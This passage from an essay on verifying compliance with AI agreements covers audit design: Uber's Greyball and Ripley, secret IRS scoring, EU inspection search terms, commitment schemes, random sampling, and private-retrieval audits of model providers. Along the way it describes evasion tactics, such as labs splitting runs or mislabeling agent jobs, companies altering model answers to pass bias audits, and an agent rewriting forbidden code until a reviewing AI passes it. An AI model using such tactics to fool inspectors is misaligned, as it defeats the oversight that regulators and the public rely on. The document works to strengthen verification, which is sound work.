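Uber's reported tools worked even if the company did not know what officials would ask. In March 2017 The New York Times described Greyball, which Uber had used in cities where it had no permission to operate. Staff looked for accounts that probably belonged to officials, such as those of people who kept opening the app near a government office or paid with a card from a police credit union. The app then showed those people cars that did not exist. Portland's transport bureau later found that Uber had used Greyball in December 2014 to refuse 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers. Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who broke its terms of service, and promised to stop using it against regulators.

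In January 2018 Bloomberg reported on another Uber tool, Ripley. When officials raided a foreign office, staff alerted a team in San Francisco, which could log off the office's computers remotely. Bloomberg counted at least two dozen uses from 2015 to 2016. In one, tax investigators with a warrant left Uber's Montreal office without the records they had come for. Uber said that it had security procedures like any other company and cooperated with lawful searches.

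Greyball depended on recognizing the officials, and Ripley on knowing that they had arrived. When a sealed program runs at the same hour every day, there is no arrival for the lab to react to. If the lab locked its computers after sending a commitment to that day's records, it would be unable to produce files it had admitted existed.

### When a disclosed question is harmless

The first premise is false for some questions. If a program adds up the operations in each recorded training run and compares the total with the treaty's limit, a lab that changes its conduct to pass has complied with the treaty. Disclosure also helps honest labs, which can run the program themselves and correct a mistake before it becomes a violation.

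Showing the lab the program in advance is dangerous when the program checks for less than the rule covers. The first version of the program for the invented rule about AI agents looked at one job at a time. A lab that had read it would know to split a large run into ten jobs. Otherwise, the lab would have to consider that the program might group related jobs. Secrecy would hide this loophole only until someone leaked the program, whereas rewriting the program to group related jobs closes the loophole even if the lab reads the code.

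The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, combines public rules with a secret check. It scores individual tax returns with a formula, called the discriminant function, that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Officials then review high-scoring returns and decide which to audit. Section 6103 of the tax code protects the formula by allowing the agency to withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981, after taxpayers Philip and Susan Long won a court ruling on access to audit data.

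The formula scores returns that people have already filed, so they cannot change those returns to lower their scores. It also leaks nothing new, because the officials who see the score already hold the return. A high score does not establish that the taxpayer broke the rules, and if an audit follows, the taxpayer learns what the auditor is asking and can reply. A lab could similarly accept a secret method for choosing which jobs to examine more closely, as long as it knew the rule and could see the examination.

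Secrecy has a drawback here too, because it makes bias harder for outsiders to detect. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere estimated that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, and traced much of the difference to how it chose which claims for a low earners' tax credit to audit. The public could not have found this by reading the selection rules, which were secret. Under an AI agreement, a lab might suspect that an inspectorate's secret formula favored one country's labs, and would have no way to check.

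### Search terms in European competition inspections

The European Commission searches companies' files for evidence of price-fixing and other breaches of competition law. Whether the company learns the search terms depends on who runs the search.

In an unannounced inspection, or dawn raid, officials copy data from the company's network onto their own system and search the copy by keyword. The European Commission's *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018) explains that the Commission does not discuss the keywords with the company or give it a list of them, because it regards them as preliminary steps toward finding relevant documents. Company staff and lawyers may watch the inspectors work, so they might still see some of the keywords on a screen.

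The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), which inspectors hand to the company at the start of an inspection, does not mention search terms, and neither does its March 2024 revision. The protections it describes apply to the search results. The company can review the documents the inspectors provisionally select and object that one contains legal advice or is unrelated to the inspection. It receives a copy of everything that goes into the case file, and the inspectors wipe their own storage before they leave. The company must preserve its records from the moment it learns of the inspection, and deleting or altering them, even through negligence, can bring a fine of up to 1 percent of its annual turnover.

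Some national authorities discuss keywords with the company, but according to the Commission, they then treat every document the keywords find as relevant and put it in the file. Companies therefore get some influence over the search under one system and over the results under the other. A lab that had to choose would usually be better off influencing the results, since they are what leaves the building.

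A dawn raid is only partly secret, because the Commission has to tell the company what it suspects and have reasonable grounds for the suspicion, and courts can check this. In July 2025 the EU's General Court annulled part of a decision to inspect the tire maker Michelin, as Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid* reports. The case also revealed how the Commission had searched transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Restricts Scope of Dawn Raids* lists some of the search phrases, including "we strive to stick to". An AI inspectorate should therefore expect that a dispute may eventually expose its secret questions.

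Courts may also act too late to protect a secret. In 2012 the General Court narrowed the inspection decisions against two cable makers, Nexans and Prysmian. The Commission writes that this had no practical effect on its file, because all the documents it had taken also fell within the narrower subject. If a court later ruled that a question about a lab's training methods had been too broad, the inspector would already know the answer.

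The Commission can also order a company to run the search itself, but then the Commission has to tell the company the search terms. In May 2020 it ordered Meta to produce every document that three executives had written or received and that contained any term on an attached list. This order replaced an earlier, broader one after exchanges with Meta, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023). Meta faced a possible penalty of €8 million a day for not complying. The terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023).

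Meta argued that such terms would catch many irrelevant documents. The General Court ruled that Meta had to challenge the terms one by one, because a vague term on the list did not make a precise one unlawful. It upheld every term that Meta had failed to challenge properly. For sensitive personal documents unrelated to the business, it approved a virtual data room, where a few officials examined them with Meta's lawyers present before choosing any for the file. In February 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court proposed dismissing Meta's appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (2026). The Commission still uses such lists, and included search terms in a 2026 request to the software company Broadcom, according to Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware*.

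Companies undergo dawn raids without reading the inspectors' queries first, so the second premise is too strong as a claim about what hosts will tolerate. But EU law requires these companies to submit, and the inspectors read their documents. A lab facing a rival state's inspectors would want a say over the results without letting anyone read its files.

### Revealing the question after fixing the records

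Commitments, which let an inspector detect later changes to records, allow a lab to read the program without being able to cheat by editing:

1. The lab sends the inspector a commitment to its records every day.
2. The inspector sends the program, with its exact question.
3. The lab reads the program and can object to anything that might reveal a secret.
4. The program checks that the records match the commitments, then answers the question.

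The lab did not know the question when it wrote its records, but it has read every line of the program before running it. Scher mentions one way to prepare for this, a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code that inspectors can audit later.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use a case involving Meta to show why the first step matters. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, run the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found. The deletions made the problem look smaller and spared Meta the cost of checking its advertisers more thoroughly. If Meta had committed each day to the full list of ads it was showing,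 it could still have deleted the ads, but the earlier lists would have proved that they had run.

The method works fully only once for each question, because a lab that has read the program can adjust next month's conduct to suit it. The lab can also guess many questions from the treaty's text. Fixing the records before the question arrives stops the lab from relabeling an agent's job afterward, but the lab can still have an employee submit the agent's next job.

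The lab also has reason to worry about late questions, because an inspector who writes each question after hearing the last answer can close in on a secret figure, as the ten questions about the size of a training run did. To prevent this, the inspector can submit sealed questions before the period begins, giving the lab a commitment to each one. The lab later checks that each opened question matches its commitment. The inspector could still cheat by submitting 50 questions and opening only the five that earlier answers had made interesting, so the agreement should require that all of them be opened or that the ones to open be chosen at random.

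An inspector who submits all the questions in January cannot follow up on a tip that arrives in June. The inspector would need a small allowance of new questions, perhaps with a neutral reviewer to confirm that each one follows from new evidence.

### Choosing records at random

The two sides can also publish the whole program and have it choose at random which records to examine. This is useful when each check takes a lot of computing or labor, such as rerunning part of a job or having a person read code. It saves no work for a simple counting program, which can read every record.

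Neither side should draw the sample alone. If the lab chose, it would avoid the forbidden jobs, and if the inspector chose, the lab might suspect the inspector of targeting its best projects. Suppose there are 100,000 jobs. After the lab has committed to the records, it also commits to a secret number, 71,204, and the inspector commits to 55,319. They reveal both numbers and add them to get 126,523. The last five digits select job 26,523. Neither side could steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. Refusing to reveal a number must count as breaking the procedure, because otherwise a side could back out of any draw it disliked.

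If 1 percent of the records violate the rule, each random record has a 99 percent chance of being clean. The chance that 300 are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the sample catches at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the inspector recognizes every violation in the sample. The chance falls quickly when violations are rarer:

| Violations among 100,000 jobs | Chance that 300 random jobs include one | Jobs needed for a 95 percent chance |
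|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 100 | 26 percent | About 2,950 |
| 20 | 6 percent | About 13,900 |
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 95,000 |
| Any number, all left out of the register | 0 | No sample is large enough |

Financial auditors have a partial solution to the problem of missing rare violations. They often sample payments in proportion to their amount, so a payment of $1 million is a thousand times as likely to be selected as one of $1,000. An AI inspector could similarly draw random chip-hours and examine the job that used each one. A single run of 2,800 chip-hours, enough to reach the draft agreement's supervision threshold, is about 0.4 percent of a month's work on 1,000 chips. With 300 draws, the inspector would have about a 69 percent chance of selecting it, compared with 0.3 percent if every job were equally likely to be drawn. Splitting the run into ten jobs would not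 change the roughly 69 percent chance of selecting at least part of it, but the inspector would have to notice that the part belonged to a larger run. An experiment a tenth the size of the full run would have only about an 11 percent chance of being selected.

Whether such odds deter cheating depends on the stakes. If a host gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *L* when caught, it can expect a net loss from cheating once the chance of detection exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*). That threshold is 10 percent if the penalty is nine times the gain, and 50 percent if the two are equal. With an 11 percent chance of detection, the small experiment would be worth the risk unless the penalty was at least about eight times the gain. A government that expected a decisive lead from its AI research might not fear any penalty that much.

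The inspector can announce these odds, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret. In a 1966 model of arms inspections, the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing a random plan and keeping to it than by hiding the plan, because the announcement can deter a violation that the inspector might otherwise have missed.

### Audits of hosts that adapt

Researchers who audit machine-learning systems have studied companies that change their answers to pass. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor faces a platform that recognizes the audit and receives every question before it has to answer any. Submitting all the questions in advance makes manipulation easier and prevents the auditor from using early answers to choose better questions. Godinot and colleagues describe a related result in which an auditor can detect manipulation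 by using independent knowledge of the right answers, provided that the company does not know exactly what the auditor knows. It may therefore be more important for an inspector to hide its other evidence than its questions.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how few answers a company has to change to pass an audit if it knows the questions. In their example, an auditor asks a model 400 questions to check whether it favors one of two equally large groups. If the difference is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. The auditor may have planted a few test questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the company's public service, but with only two answers changed, probably neither will be to a test question.

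The proposed remedy is to hide the audit in a larger set of questions. The two sides agree on, say, 2,000 questions, and the company answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches 400 of the answers at random using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the company's computer combines it with the whole database, and only the auditor can decrypt the reply. Each lookup took about a millisecond in a very small database and 3.6 seconds in one of eight gigabytes.

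A company that wants a 95 percent chance of passing now has to make a large safety margin of changes, because it doesn't know which 400 answers count. The formulas in the paper give these results for five test questions, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognized:

| | Company knows the 400 questions | Audit hidden among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 2 | About 220 |
| Share of answers changed | 0.5 percent | 11 percent |
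| Chance that a test question exposes the change | 2 percent | 37 percent |

The improvement comes almost entirely from the safety margin. A company that accepts a roughly even chance of passing could get it by changing only about ten of the 2,000 answers, the same 0.5 percent as before. The paper proves that 220 changes are enough to pass reliably, but it doesn't prove that a company willing to risk failing needs that many. The example also requires a lenient limit, because the company has to aim about 21 percentage points below it.

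Godinot and colleagues then applied their formulas to models trained on data about credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. When a simulated company tried to conceal half of its bias, hiding the audit from the company often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only about 8 percent of examples, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 test questions. They calculated these chances instead of auditing a company that was trying to cheat, so the results illustrate the theory more than they test it.

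A lab inspection could use the same design. The lab would label every job in its register as launched by a person or an agent, and the inspector would privately look up jobs it already knew about, such as ones it had submitted itself or ones an informant had described. If the lab had mislabeled a tenth of its jobs, an inspector checking 50 known jobs would almost certainly find a false label, but if the lab had mislabeled only 20 jobs in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 percent.

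### Code the lab never reads

Sometimes the inspector cannot reveal the question even after the records can no longer be changed, because the lab might use it to identify an informant. The lab could then run a program it has never read, inside a compartment with no network connection, and release a single bit of output at an agreed time. It would be relying on the one-bit limit, rather than its own review of the program, to protect its confidential information.

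That limit is weaker than it appears, because one-bit answers can gradually reveal a training method, and a lab that cannot read the programs cannot tell whether this is happening. Four answers a year would carry only half a character of text, but one of them could still reveal whether the lab uses a particular technique. Restricting the hidden code to approved functions, as in the design for Google's 2026 pilot, controls where the data can go but not what the final bit means.

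A better arrangement lets the lab read all of the program except one value, such as the fingerprint in the earlier search for an informant's model. The lab can then see that the answer will reveal only whether it has one particular file.

### Matching the method to the question

How much the lab should know depends on how easily it could use the knowledge to cheat:

| Question | What the lab knows when it writes its records | What stays hidden |
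|---|---|---|
| Did any training run exceed the limit? | The whole program | Nothing |
| Did the lab run only approved code? | The whole program | Nothing |
| Did jobs do what their records claim? | How inspectors will rerun a job | Which jobs, until the records are fixed |
| Does any code contain a forbidden new method? | The rule and some examples | The reviewer's exact instructions, until the code is fixed |
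| Does the lab have a model that an informant described? | The program | The model's fingerprint, permanently |

The first two questions can be public because software can check every record against the rule. For reruns, choosing jobs at random is enough. The lab gains little from knowing the procedure, since it would have to prepare every job to pass a rerun.

Questions about new methods are harder, because a lab that had the reviewing AI and its instructions could have one of its own agents rewrite a forbidden method until the reviewer passed it. The parties could prepare ten reviewers and draw one at random after the lab had committed to its code. If a disguise fooled seven of the ten, the draw would expose it 30 percent of the time. But if the lab had approved all ten beforehand, it could practice against each of them. Sealed instructions avoid this, because the lab reads them only after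 it commits to its code and before the review runs. The inspectorate would then have to keep writing new instructions, since the lab could practice against any it had already read.
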